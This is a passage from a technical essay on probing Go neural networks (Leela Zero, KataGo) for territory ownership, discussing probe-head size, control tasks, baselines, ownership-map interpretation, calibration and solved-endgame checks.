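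Researchers could repeat the same test at different stages of a network's training. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) recounts that McGrath and colleagues probed AlphaZero's chess network at many depths and stages of training. They found that it represented the bishop pair, the advantage of having both bishops, most clearly late in training and in the middle to late layers. Leela Zero's public networks would allow a similar study. Wu used roughly every fifth one from LZ30 to LZ225 as opponents for KataGo, and ownership heads attached to those networks could show whether information about territory appeared early or only once the program was strong.

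### How large the head should be

The size of a head affects how much we can infer about the trunk from the head's accuracy. The table lists the number of trainable parameters in heads on a 256-channel trunk and, for comparison, in the hobby project's complete network.

| Design | Parameters | Reads directly |
|---|---|---|
| 1×1 head | 256 + 1 = 257 | the point itself |
| 3×3 head | 9 × 256 + 1 = 2,305 | the point and its eight neighbours |
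| Two 3×3 layers with 64 channels between them | 148,097 | a 5×5 area |
| Hobby project's network, trained from scratch | about 350,000 | up to 12 points away in each direction |

The last network had no pretrained trunk. Its input was the stones, grouped by number of liberties, a marker for ko and a grid marking the extent of the board. It predicted 80% of final owners correctly over whole games, and more than 96% at the end of most games. An attached head of similar size could do as well using only the positions of the stones, provided the trunk's output still contained them. That accuracy would confirm that ownership can be learned, but would not show whether Leela Zero had learned it.

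Hewitt and Liang (2019) note in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if activations preserve all the information in the input, a sufficiently flexible probe with enough data can learn any task from them. A 1×1 head avoids most of this problem because it can't combine information from different points.

A head can also be too small. The trunk might encode ownership in a way that no weighted sum can extract, for example if one channel's meaning reversed depending on another channel's value. A 1×1 head would then fail even though later layers could use the information. It is best to test several sizes, starting with the smallest, and to find out where any improvement comes from.

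A head with 2,305 parameters may outperform one with 257 for several reasons. The larger head might compute something about the local arrangement of stones. It might only average the trunk's noisy estimates at neighbouring points, which usually have the same owner. Or the trunk might store information about a point at an adjacent point, as happens in Leela Zero.

### Where Leela Zero stores information

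Leela Zero's policy head normally reads the output of the last block, but it also gives meaningful results when applied to earlier ones. The shape of the board is recognisable from the start, and in two example positions the strongest moves already stood out after about ten blocks. Averaged over 50 positions from real games, the output did not come close to the final policy until after block 30. The policy head reads information about each point from a particular place and particular channels, so these results suggest that most information keeps its position throughout the trunk. Many channels also keep the same role for many blocks, though some change partway through.

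One exception matters for a 1×1 head. In the last block, channel 166 closely resembles the final policy, with high values at good moves. Channel 24 has much the same pattern, shifted down one row. The shift leaves the top row free for information about passing, which has no point of its own on the board.

If a channel with information about territory were shifted in the same way, its value at D10 would describe D11. This would often do no harm, since neighbouring points usually have the same owner. But along a horizontal border, a 1×1 head that relied on this channel would assign one row of points to the wrong side. The channel would also have no information about the bottom row, because that information would have been shifted off the board. A 3×3 head could avoid the error at D10 because it also reads D9, where the information about D10 is.

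A head that reads only a point and the one directly below it would have 2 × 256 + 1 = 513 parameters. If it did as well as the 3×3 head, and a head that read the point above instead gained little, the shift would be the likely explanation. If all neighbours helped about equally, averaging would be more likely. The known shifts are in channels related to the policy, and nobody has published a check for them in channels related to territory.

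Leela Zero's trunk also treats different orientations of the same position differently. Among four rotated or reflected copies of one artificial position, the probability of passing was two to three times as high in one as in the others. An ownership test should therefore use all eight orientations of each board. It should also report accuracy on the edges separately, since the trunk stores information about the whole position there.

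### Comparing against an untrained trunk

The accuracy of an attached head means little without a comparison. One control trains the same head directly on Leela Zero's 18 input grids. A 1×1 head has only 19 parameters in this case and bases each prediction on what has occupied a single point over the last eight time steps. It can assign each stone to the side that played it, but it has almost no information about who will own an empty point. This control is too easy to beat, because even a useless trunk would mix in information from neighbouring points.

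A trunk with the same architecture and random weights is a fairer comparison. Its convolutions combine the stones around each point in 256 arbitrary ways, so a head may be able to roughly count the friendly and enemy stones nearby. Any advantage the trained trunk has over this one must come from what the network learned. Tomlin and colleagues used this control for their imitation network and found that Go terms were significantly easier to predict from the trained version.

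In the Othello research, probes on an untrained network failed, which *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) treats as evidence that success on the trained network reflects learned structure. An ownership head on an untrained Go trunk probably wouldn't fail so completely, because the colour of nearby stones is a good clue to who owns a point. The difference in performance between the trained and untrained trunks would therefore be more informative than whether the control fails.

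### Control tasks with arbitrary labels

Hewitt and Liang's control tasks measure how much a probe can learn by memorising. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe uses the activations of the language model ELMo to label each word as a noun, verb and so on. For the control, they gave every distinct word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so the probe had to memorise the tags. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control.

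| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the largest was far better at memorising arbitrary tags, so its extra tenth of a point is no reason to prefer it. A linear probe on ELMo's first layer was also more accurate than one on the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Small differences in accuracy between Leela Zero's blocks could be misleading in the same way. A recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still presents selectivity as a check on probes.

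Go has no words, so a control task needs something else that recurs, such as the pattern of stones in the 3×3 area around a point. Away from the edge there are 3⁹ = 19,683 arrangements of black, white and empty, including some that can't legally occur, and each could get a random owner.

Another option is to base the control on the point itself. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses two such controls for language models, based on a state's position in a chain of reasoning. The first gives every state at one position the same random label. In Go, D4 might always be assigned to the player to move and E4 to the opponent. A 1×1 head uses the same weights everywhere, so it could learn this only if the point could be identified from the activations. If each of the 361 points had its own fixed set of activations, 257 parameters would almost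 certainly be enough to fit a random assignment.

The second control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. In Go, D4 on one board would be labeled with the final owner of D4 on another. The head could still learn how often the player to move gets D4, but not how that depends on the stones. In the language-model experiments, all 50 probes at the layers the paper focuses on beat this control.

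*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022), which examines AlphaZero on the connection game Hex, trains control probes on boards whose cells are randomly rearranged, using the same rearrangement for every board and keeping the original labels. This would be awkward in Go because rearranging the points would break chains apart and could leave stones without liberties. A drop in accuracy might then only reflect how strange the boards were.

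A high control score is also hard to interpret. Hewitt and Liang assume that it can only come from the probe, because the labels are random. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this after its own method reached 74.48% on random word tags, despite other evidence that the method was selective. Random labels can still be easy to predict if the activations clearly identify what each label is attached to. A Go trunk is likely to preserve the exact stones around a point, so a high score on the 3×3 patterns might come from the trunk as much as from the head.

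A 257-parameter head trained on several million labels is unlikely to memorise individual boards. It is more likely to succeed by inferring ownership from nearby stones, and training the same head on an untrained trunk tests for this directly. Control tasks become more useful as the head grows.

### KataGo's inputs

KataGo is the stronger program but a poor subject for this test. Even apart from its joint head, its input contains much of the answer. In the version Wu describes, the trunk receives 18 board-shaped grids, nine of which contain facts that a network would otherwise have to work out from the stones. Three of the nine mark stones with one, two or three liberties, four concern ladders, and two mark each side's pass-alive area.

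On the small board with the dead black stone at E5, every point is in one side's pass-alive area, so the two grids together form the complete ownership map, with E5 assigned to White. A head could reproduce the map perfectly even if the trunk only passed its input along.

Leaving pass-alive points out of the test would remove that shortcut but not the others. The ladder inputs identify some stones that the opponent can capture by force, and liberty counts help predict which side will win a capturing race. These inputs would make it hard to tell how much the trunk had learned beyond what it was given.

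Wu's ablations don't provide a clean alternative, because no run left out the Go-specific inputs and the ownership target together. Leela Zero has neither.

### Why overall accuracy is misleading

Even with the right network and controls, a high percentage can be reached without distinguishing living groups from dead ones. For example, a simple rule might assign every stone to its own colour and every empty point to the colour of the nearest stone. In an invented late position on a 19×19 board, this rule gets only 10 dead stones and the 15 points around them wrong, so it scores 336 out of 361, or 93%.

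Now suppose an attached head identifies the group as dead and gets 20 of those 25 points right, but makes 20 mistakes along borders elsewhere.

| Predictor | Dead group and surroundings | Rest of the board | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest stone | 0 of 25 | 336 of 336 | 336 of 361 (93%) |
| Attached head | 20 of 25 | 316 of 336 | 336 of 361 (93%) |

The totals are identical, although only the head has any information about the dead group. For the same reason, the hobby project's figure of more than 96% is hard to interpret without a nearest-stone score for the same games. Othello-GPT's probes had a similar baseline, which always chose the most common colour for each square at each stage of the game. In Go, that baseline would be much weaker than the nearest-stone rule, since either player can own almost any point.

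The test should therefore report separate results for dead stones and contested points. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* partly addresses this by comparing its maps only on empty points, so that stones on their owner's territory can't inflate the agreement. But this also removes dead stones, where a good prediction would be most informative. The paper compares the average error, mostly between 0.15 and 0.35, with the 0.667 expected from random numbers between −1 and +1, but the nearest-stone rule would be a much harder baseline to beat.

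If the test used only the points where the rule fails, a head that always predicted the opposite of the rule would get them all right. The test set also needs living groups, preferably ones that are surrounded and about as large as the dead ones. If half the groups live, a head that always answers "dead" or always answers "alive" scores 50%. Each group should count once, so that a few large groups don't dominate the result.

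Contested points may have no single correct owner, so they need another measure. Instead of marking the head's output right or wrong, researchers can play the position out repeatedly and compare the output with the average result.

### The territory channel in a move-prediction network

The territory-like channels that Wu found in December 2017, in a network trained only to predict human moves, are one sign that such a test might succeed. They were in the policy head, and the network averaged them over the whole board before choosing a move. Each side's areas had their own channel, so the averages gave a rough measure of who was ahead. Wu suggested that the network used this to choose between safe and risky moves. A player who is behind has more reason to take risks, so knowing the score would help in predicting human moves.

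A visualisation of one position can show that a channel resembles a territory map there, but not how accurate the channel is. A channel that only spread each player's colour outwards from the stones would look like territory on most boards, for the same reason the nearest-stone rule scores 93% in the invented example.

The dead white group is therefore the most informative part of Wu's images. A channel in a later network marked it correctly, whereas spreading the colours outwards would probably have given that area to White. But this is a single group, and a channel that marked only half of all dead groups correctly would have an even chance of getting it right.

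Researchers could easily measure the channel properly. They would choose it in advance, fit one weight and one constant to turn its activations into ownership predictions, and score those predictions on dead and living groups from new games. This would be an attached head with two parameters. The 257-parameter version uses all the trunk's channels at once, so nobody has to find the right one by eye.

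## Reading an ownership map

A value on an ownership map is an average over the ways the game could continue. If the player to move ends up with a point with probability *p* and the opponent does with probability *r*, the ideal value is

$$y = p - r$$

If neither player gets a point, they share it. An ownership value of 0.6 can mean that the player gets the point in 80% of games and the opponent in 20%, or that the player gets it in 60% and they share it in the rest. *The ProfessionAl Go annotation datasEt (PAGE)* (2022), which adds KataGo's statistics to a collection of professional games, accordingly describes ownership as an expected value.

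The average depends on who is assumed to be playing. In lightvector's early map of a black stone on the 4-4 point, White was more likely to end up with the 3-3 point than with the 2-2 point, which is deeper in the corner. lightvector explained to a puzzled forum user that a white stone that invades at 3-3 usually survives, but in some of these sequences Black still gets the 2-2 point.

The small board with a dead white stone at A1 and Black to move shows how players' habits can affect the values. Suppose Black captures the stone in 80% of games, and both players pass immediately in the other 20%. The value for Black at A1 is then 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. At A2 to A5 it is 0.8, because the players share those points when they pass early. Between perfect players, all five values would be 1. The values are lower here because the players sometimes pass too soon, not because there is any doubt that the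 white stone is dead.

The same caution applies to maps of human games. If KataGo would save a group with a difficult move, the map may show the group as safe even though most amateurs would lose it.

### Values near zero

Very different situations can produce a value of 0:

| Situation | Player to move gets it | Opponent gets it | Shared | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared liberty in a seki | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 |
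| Neutral point that either side may fill | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0 |
| Point in a large group that lives half the time | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0 |
| Point in a fight that may end in seki | 30% | 30% | 40% | 0 |

The second and third rows are identical, even though the neutral point changes the score by at most a point or two and the group could decide the game.

This ambiguity matters to anyone who uses a map to find contested areas automatically. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli and colleagues treat an empty point as contested if the absolute value of its ownership lies between 0.05 and 0.75. They then group adjacent contested points into zones and discard single-point zones. The upper threshold removes points that one side will probably get, and the lower one is meant to remove neutral points. As they acknowledge, the lower threshold can also remove unsettled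 points, and a perfectly balanced fight would disappear from the analysis. Repeating the analysis with a lower threshold of 0.01 changed the level of their tension measure but not its course over a game. This supports their conclusions about tension, but it doesn't make the thresholds reliable for classifying individual points.

KataGo's analysis engine can help to separate the cases by reporting how much the predicted ownership of each point varies across the positions in its search. In a stable seki, the predictions should stay near 0, but in a fight that the search can resolve, they should move towards +1 after some moves and −1 after others. A small variation doesn't prove that a point is neutral, since the search may not have gone far enough to settle the fight.

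### The network's output and the search average

The map that KataGo's analysis tools normally report is an average over the positions in the search, not the ownership head's output for the position on the board. The difference can be large even in a short search. Suppose the network gives a point a value of −0.8, and the search then examines 19 later positions in which the value averages +0.6. If every position counts equally, the reported value is

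$$\frac{-0.8+19\times 0.6}{20}=0.53$$

The network's original output predicted that the player to move would probably lose the point, but the averaged map shows that the player will probably keep it. The original output makes up only a twentieth of that average.

The average also depends on which moves the search visited most. In an example in KataGo's documentation, 495 of 500 visits go to a single move and only four to the three alternatives. A map from that search would almost entirely describe what happens after that move. The engine can therefore also report a separate map for each candidate move.

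The averaged map is usually more useful for reviewing a game, because the search may have found a capture that the network missed. But it is unsuitable for testing what the network represents. If the averaged map correctly shows a group as dead, the network may have recognised this in the original position, or only several moves later in the search, when the group was nearly captured. Only the network's output for the original position can distinguish these possibilities.

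KataGo's documentation lists separate fields for the network's own estimates of the winner and score, but not for its ownership map. The simplest way to get the network's own map is to limit the search to one visit, so that the average contains only the current position. KataGo normally evaluates a position in one randomly chosen orientation, but a researcher can have it average all eight, which reduces noise without looking ahead.

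Search doesn't always improve on the network. Husna and Müller describe a study of Leela Chess Zero, the chess counterpart of Leela Zero, in which a small search sometimes replaced the network's correct endgame move with a wrong one. AutoGo, an online Go program, displays its network's estimates of winning chances alongside the search averages, so users can see where search changed them. An ownership test could likewise report the maps from before and after search, as long as it credits the network only with the first.

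An ownership value is the network's prediction or, after a longer search, an average of many predictions, most of them for positions in which the stones' fate is still open. Even with one visit, when KataGo has examined no variations, the network can output 0.5. Some users interpret a value as the share of variations in which something happened. In *KataGo does not show influence* (2019), a forum discussion, one player took the map to mean that certain stones "got captured" in about a quarter of the variations KataGo examined, but added that this might be a misinterpretation. That proportion is a reasonable reading of a value of 0.5, although KataGo doesn't obtain it by counting captures.

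### Adding up the map

The values of a correct map add up to the expected score before komi. Each point contributes +1 to the margin if the player to move owns it, −1 if the opponent does and 0 if they share it, so

$$\sum_{\text{points}} y = E[\text{player's area}-\text{opponent's area}]$$

On the first small board, with the dead black stone at E5, Black owns 10 points and White owns 15, so the values from Black's side add up to −5. On the board with the dead white stone at A1, perfect play also gives −5, but an immediate double pass gives Black 5 points and White 16, a margin of −11. If the players pass early in 20% of games, the expected margin is 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × (−11) = −6.2. The values on the map also add up to −6.2, with 5 for Black's stones, 0.6 for A1, 3.2 for the four empty points above it and −15 for White's area.

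The sum is exact even when the outcomes at different points are linked, because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages. The sum is much less reliable when the map comes from a network. In 2019 lightvector warned that small errors on individual points can accumulate across the board. If a network overestimated one player's ownership by 0.02 at all 361 points, nobody would notice on the map, but the total would be wrong by 7.2 points. If the errors were instead independent and equally likely to go either way, they would typically add up to only about 0.4 points.

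KataGo predicts the score separately from the ownership map, and nothing in training requires the two to agree exactly. In *KataGo does not show influence*, lightvector compares this to asking a professional for the probability of owning each of the 361 points, making them forget their answers, and then asking for the score. The probabilities would probably not add up to that score. A mismatch between the map and the score is a sign that at least one of them is wrong, but it doesn't show which.

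The map's total may also differ from the lead on the screen because "ahead by ten points" can mean two things: that a player would win by an average of ten points if KataGo finished the game against itself, or that the game would be even if the player had ten points fewer. In *Can We Stop Calling Kata "scoreMean" Points?*, another forum discussion, lightvector gives an example in which these meanings differ greatly. A player can choose a quiet move that leads to a certain loss by about four points, or a complicated one that offers a small chance of winning but usually loses by much more. KataGo chooses the complicated move and loses by 20 points on average, even though the player needs only four more points to make the game even.

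If the player got into this position through a four-point mistake in an otherwise even game, the average score would make the mistake look like a 20-point one. The average also depends on how much risk a particular version of KataGo takes. lightvector reports in *Can We Stop Calling Kata "scoreMean" Points?* that a new test version underestimated score differences, whereas earlier ones had overestimated them. KataGo now shows the lead, which is the number of points that would make the game even, and keeps the average score in a separate field.

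The ownership map corresponds to the average self-play score, since its labels come from finished self-play games. In the documentation's example, a handicap game with a komi of 7.5, Black has a lead of 8.2 points but an expected self-play margin of 10.5. A map consistent with that margin would add up to about 18 before komi. Someone who subtracted komi and compared the result with the displayed lead would find them more than two points apart, even if every value on the map were right.

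### How points depend on one another

An ownership map gives the chances for each point separately and does not show which points will be won or lost together. Suppose the player to move leads by 4.5 points on the rest of the board, after komi, and the ten remaining points each have an ownership value of 0. If all ten belong to one group that lives or dies, the player wins by 14.5 or loses by 5.5, each half the time.

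If each point is instead an independent coin toss, the player needs only three of the ten, because a three-to-seven split still leaves a lead of half a point. Of the 1,024 equally likely outcomes, 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 give the player fewer than three, so the player wins the other 968, or 94.5%. In a third case, the points form two equal areas and each player will take one, so the player always wins by 4.5 points.

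| How the ten points behave | Final margin | Chance of winning | Criticality of each point |
|---|---|---|---|
| All go to the same player | +14.5 or −5.5 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Each is an independent coin toss | from −5.5 to +14.5 | 94.5% | 0.035 |
| Each player always gets five | +4.5 | 100% | 0 |

The three maps are identical, and so are the expected scores.

The last column uses a measure from the Monte Carlo programs that preceded neural networks. Coulom (2009), in *Criticality*, proposed it for the program Crazy Stone as an estimate of how important it is to own a point in order to win. It compares how often the winner owns the point with how often this would happen if owning the point and winning were unrelated. In *N* playouts, Coulom defines the criticality of point *x* as

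$$c(x)=\frac{v(x)}{N}-\left(\frac{w(x)}{N}\cdot\frac{W}{N}+\frac{b(x)}{N}\cdot\frac{B}{N}\right)$$

Here *v(x)* is the number of playouts in which the winner owns the point. *W* and *B* are the numbers of playouts that White and Black win, and *w(x)* and *b(x)* are the numbers in which White and Black own the point.

When the ten points all go to the same player, the winner always owns each of them, compared with an expected 50%, so the criticality is 0.5. When independent coin tosses decide the points, the winner owns a given point in 53.5% of games, only slightly more than expected. Calculating criticality requires the final boards of individual playouts, because averaging them into a map discards the connection between ownership and winning.

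A lopsided score distribution can even give the likely loser a positive expected score. The forum user xela, replying to Gomoto (2019) in *Score mean versus probability*, describes a player who will win by 50 points if a large enemy group dies and otherwise lose by 2. If the group dies in 10% of games, the player's average margin is 0.1 × 50 − 0.9 × 2 = +3.2, although the player loses nine games out of ten. The average is positive whenever the chance of killing the group is above about 4%.

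Predictions for a range of scores supply some of the missing information. In an example in *Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go*, CGI's network estimates Black's chance of winning at 80% when Black receives 3.5 points and 34% when Black gives 7.5 points. This implies about a 46% chance that the margin on the board falls between a 3-point lead for White and a 7-point lead for Black. The same network can produce an ownership map, but the map alone is not enough to calculate this figure. KataGo predicts a full distribution of scores, which would distinguish the three cases in the table but would not show which points were connected.

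Comparing several maps can reveal connections between areas. Cerioli and colleagues give the player whose turn it is an extra stone on a random empty point, run KataGo again and record how the predicted ownership around each group or zone changes. For each pair of areas, they multiply the two changes and average the products over five trials. A large positive average suggests that the areas tend to shift towards the same player, and a large negative one suggests that they tend to shift in opposite directions. This measures how KataGo's predictions respond to an extra stone, so it is only indirect evidence of how the areas' final owners are related.

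### Calibration

A map is *calibrated* if its probabilities match what happens. Of all the points where the network gives the player to move an 80% chance of ownership, that player should end up owning about 80%. To check this, researchers convert the map values to the 0-to-1 scale of the ownership loss and sort the predictions into narrow bins. They then compare the average prediction in each bin with the average label, counting shared points as half.

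Sports analysts do the same with predictions of who will win. For example, *Valuing Player Actions in Counter-Strike* (2020) divides a video-game model's predictions into 100 bins of equal width and plots the average prediction in each bin against the actual frequency of wins. If the model is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal.

Combining all phases of the game can hide errors that cancel out. In this invented example, each row contains points that a network gave the player to move an 80% chance of owning:

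| Phase | Predictions | Points the player got | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before move 100 | 5,000 | 3,500 | 70% |
| From move 100 on | 5,000 | 4,500 | 90% |
| Whole game | 10,000 | 8,000 | 80% |

The network looks perfectly calibrated over the whole game, but it is overconfident early and underconfident late. *nflWAR* (2018), a study of American football, checks for such errors by plotting calibration separately for each quarter, and finds its model well calibrated in all four. A Go study could divide games by move number. It should also check one-sided endgames separately, because KataGo's training includes fewer of those positions.

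A network can be well calibrated in every phase of a game but make more informative predictions in some phases than in others. Early in a game, a calibrated network may give most points values near 0, while late in the game it should give most of them values near +1 or −1. A network that always output 0 would be calibrated if the player to move got half the points on average, but its map would be useless. A calibration plot should therefore be reported with a measure of accuracy, such as the ownership loss.

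Late in the game, the extreme bins matter most because they contain most of the board. With 300 apparently settled points, a real error rate of 1% means three wrong points per board, and a rate of 3% means nine. These rates would be hard to tell apart on a plot that runs from 0 to 100%, but nine points could be an entire group. Plotting dead stones, living stones and empty points separately would help find such errors.

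The large number of predictions can make the results look more certain than they are. *Valuing Player Actions in Counter-Strike* mentions a criticism of its training method, that neighbouring game states are highly correlated. Neighbouring positions in a Go game are correlated too, as are the points within each position, so researchers should estimate the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole games and redrawing the plot.

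Calibration also depends on who finishes the game. If KataGo's map is calibrated for its own self-play, it may still be overconfident about games between amateurs, who more often let dead groups live and lose living ones. That alone wouldn't be a flaw in the ownership head, which was trained on games between much stronger players.

### Comparing KataGo's maps with Leela Zero's games

An ownership map can also be checked against games played by a different program. Cerioli and colleagues did this with 200 Leela Zero playouts from each of 50 positions, scoring the final boards under Tromp-Taylor rules. The positions came from between moves 20 and 200 of games between AlphaGo and professional players. KataGo's maps came from searches of 20 visits, so they reflect search as well as the network's output.

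The correlation on empty points was mostly above 0.70 and tended to rise as the game went on. Even in the positions with the largest errors, Cerioli and colleagues judged that the two programs broadly agreed about which groups were alive and where the main borders lay. The mean error was mostly between 0.15 and 0.35, and chance can explain only a small part of it. With 200 games, random variation should move the average at an evenly contested point by about 0.06 and at a settled point by less.

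Later in the game, the mean error rose slightly even as the correlation improved. Cerioli and colleagues attribute the rise in error to the values becoming more extreme. Early on, two programs that disagree about a point might give it values of 0.1 and 0.3. Near the end, they might give it +1 and −1, a difference of 2, so disagreement over a few border points can raise the mean error.

An invented example shows that this explanation is arithmetically possible. Suppose early in the game one map has equal numbers of points at +0.2 and −0.2, and the other map differs from it by 0.15 at every point, up or down at random. The mean error is 0.15 and the correlation is about 0.80. Later, all the values are +1 or −1, and the maps disagree on eight points out of 100, four in each direction. The mean error has risen to 0.16 and the correlation to 0.84.

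Two differences between the programs could also contribute. Leela Zero aims only to win, so it may give up border points once the result is clear, while KataGo keeps playing for the margin. AlphaGo won most of its games against professionals, so many of the later positions may have been one-sided. Leela Zero may also pass without capturing dead stones, which Tromp-Taylor scoring counts as alive. On the small board with the dead stone at E5, this would change three of the ten empty points from White's to shared, which alone would produce a mean error of 0.3. Rescoring the same final boards after removing dead stones would show how much this matters.

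The comparison is good evidence that KataGo's maps are not just a peculiarity of its ownership head, since another program's play leads to similar territory. It is weaker evidence about Leela Zero's network, because the network could misjudge a dead group in the starting position and the program could still capture it 30 moves later, once the capture was within reach of its search.

The random baseline also makes the agreement look more impressive than it is. Even a map that gives every point a value of 0 can do much better than random numbers. If Leela Zero's averages early in a game were around +0.3 or −0.3, the all-zero map would have a mean error of about 0.3, within the range that Cerioli and colleagues report for KataGo. The study would be more convincing if it also compared KataGo's maps with the all-zero map and the nearest-stone rule.

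KataGo and Leela Zero both learned through self-play with similar networks and searches, so they may share mistakes, and their maps could agree but both be wrong. When the maps differ, comparing them doesn't show which program is right. Endgames small enough for a program to solve exactly would provide correct answers to check both maps against.

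## Checking the network against solved endgames

KataGo's ownership labels come from self-play, so they include any mistakes the program regularly makes. Solved endgames provide an independent check because an exact solver proves the result under perfect play, though only for positions simple enough to solve.

Even late endgames are too large for ordinary exact search. Müller's *Decomposition Search* reports that alpha-beta search, a standard method for solving games, becomes impractical with about 15 moves left. Müller's solver divides the board into parts and solves each one separately, so it can handle endgames whose solutions exceed 60 moves.

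### Splitting the board into local games

*Experiments in Computer Go Endgames* (Müller and Gasser, 1996) describes a program that uses an extension of Benson's algorithm to find safe stones and safe territory. It treats each connected patch of the remaining points as a local game. Safe stones separate the patches, so a move in one cannot affect the score in another.

The program then explores each local game to the end, including sequences in which one player moves twice in a row, because the opponent may have played elsewhere. It writes the result as a pair, with the outcome if Black moves first on the left and the outcome if White does on the right. In {1 | 0}, Black gets one point by moving first and none if White moves first. An outcome can itself be a smaller game. In {{0 | −1} | −2}, White gets two points by moving first, while a black move leaves the game {0 | −1}.

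Both of these come from Müller and Gasser's worked example. Suppose they are the only local games left and Black is to move.

| Black's first move | What follows | Total for Black |
|---|---|---|
| In {1 \| 0} | White takes two points in the other game | 1 − 2 = −1 |
| In {{0 \| −1} \| −2} | White moves in one of the two remaining games and Black in the other | 0 |

If Black takes the point immediately, Black finishes one point worse overall. To avoid trying every order of moves, the solver calculates each move's *incentive*, which is how much the move improves its local game. A move is optimal if its incentive is at least as good as all the others. When some incentives can't be ranked against each other, the solver searches the moves that haven't been ruled out.

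This method doesn't work for ko fights because they let a local game return to an earlier position. Müller and Gasser bound the result by assuming first that Black wins every ko, and then that White does. If the two bounds match, the ko doesn't affect the result.

### A point that goes to whoever moves first

On this small board, only A1 and B1 remain open.

```
    A B C D E
5   . X O O .
4   X X O . .
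3   . X O O O
2   X X O . .
1   . . O O .
```

Both groups are pass-alive. Black has eyes at A5 and A3, and White has two enclosed areas on the right. Whoever moves first plays B1 and owns it. Black gets A1 either way, because Black replies there if White plays B1.

| | Black to move | White to move |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of B1 | Black | White |
| Correct output at B1 | +1 | +1 |
| Owner of A1 | Black | Black |
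| Correct output at A1 | +1 | −1 |
| Area score before komi | Black 10, White 15 | Black 9, White 16 |

The output is relative to the player to move, so it stays at +1 at B1 even though the owner changes. On a display of Black's territory, B1 would switch from +1 to −1 and every other point would stay the same. A head that ignored whose turn it was might output 0 at B1, which is wrong in both cases.

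### Husna and Müller's test of KataGo

Husna and Müller used an exact solver to check KataGo's moves, starting with 22 puzzles from Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe's book *Mathematical Go*. In each one, White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play. Husna (2024) recounts in *Analyzing KataGo* that Berlekamp once set up such a position against a Japanese champion and won, then switched colours and won again.

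The solver could not prove that all the walls in the original puzzles were safe, so Husna and Müller also used modified versions with stronger walls and the same local values. They then had the solver play perfect games from nine modified puzzles, which produced 126 more positions. Another 371 came from simplified versions of puzzle C.11, which has 29 local games on a full-size board. In the simplified versions, most of these local games had become safe territory.

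The weak KataGo network had 6 blocks and 96 channels, and the strong one had 18 blocks and 384 channels. A move counted as correct if it was in the solver's set of optimal moves. The table shows success rates averaged over five runs.

| Positions | Weak policy | Strong policy | Weak, 100 visits | Strong, 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 original puzzles | 40.0% | 58.2% | 43.6% | 73.6% |
| 22 modified puzzles | 35.5% | 61.8% | 40.9% | 77.3% |
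| 126 from perfect games | 78.4% | 94.3% | 84.0% | 98.3% |
| 371 from C.11 | 95.8% | 99.6% | 97.4% | 99.7% |

The high scores in the last two rows are less impressive than they look. The derived positions often have between four and ten winning moves, whereas most of the puzzles have only one or two. Many derived positions also come from the same game, so they are not independent tests. The puzzles are harder, but there are only 22 of them, so the strong network's improvement from 58.2% to 73.6% amounts to between three and four puzzles.

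Some mistakes were elementary. In one position with only three unsettled points, the weak network's policy chose G9 when only D7 won. Husna and Müller found that KataGo had trouble with long corridors of similar value and often chose a simple capture over a slightly larger gain.

KataGo also played against the solver. It took White, the winning side, in 120 positions from the perfect games and won 109 of them (90.8%). It won all 333 matches from the C.11 positions. The paper gives KataGo's search in these matches as 500 visits, but Husna's thesis gives 100 for the same results. The 90.8% is lower than the 98.3% for single moves because one mistake can lose a game. If KataGo had a 98.3% chance of getting each move right, it would get six in a row right about 90% of the time.

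Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison with a newer network. KataGo's *About This Run* lists a larger 28-block series from May 2024, which it described at the time as by far the strongest per visit, and the project has since moved to transformers. These newer networks may well solve more of the puzzles, so the percentages may not apply to KataGo today.

### Puzzle C.3 and deeper search

More search did not reliably fix the errors. Husna and Müller doubled the search ten times, from 100 visits to 102,400. The weak network improved steadily but still solved only about 60% of the original and modified puzzles. The strong network improved at first and then got worse.

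In the original puzzle C.3, White's only winning move is K1. *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play* (Haque, Husna and colleagues, 2024) reports that KataGo's policy gave K1 a probability of 10%, compared with 35%, 17% and 11% for three losing moves. KataGo never chose K1, even with about 200,000 visits. After 25,600 visits, nearly all further search went to F11, one of the losing moves. KataGo put White's chance of winning at roughly 30 to 34%, when the correct figure was 100%.

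In the modified C.11, KataGo found a winning move, P9, after about 1,600 visits, but switched to C5, a losing move, when it searched longer. It gave high estimates to both winning and losing moves, so small changes in those estimates could change its choice. More visits help only if the network can evaluate positions further down the tree more easily, and here those positions seem to have contained the same subtle differences.

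### What half a point does to a map

Husna and Müller scored moves and examined win rates but did not score ownership maps. We therefore can't tell from their results how much of the board KataGo misjudged, and the map for C.3 could have been almost entirely right.

Suppose White wins a full-size game by half a point under area scoring, and a map assigns one of White's points to Black. The map is right at 360 of 361 points, or 99.7%, but the error lowers White's margin by two points, from +0.5 to −1.5, which makes Black the winner. Under Japanese rules, which the study used, losing one point of territory would change White's margin from +0.5 to −0.5.

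A bias of only 0.0014 against White at every point would also cancel the half-point lead, because small errors add up across the board. Such a bias would barely change the ownership loss.

Half-point puzzles are therefore a severe test of move choice but a poor indirect test of what the network knows about territory. A network could choose the wrong move in C.3 even if its ownership map were 99.7% accurate. To measure the map's accuracy, researchers would have to compare it directly with the final owner of each point.

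### Scoring ownership on solved endgames

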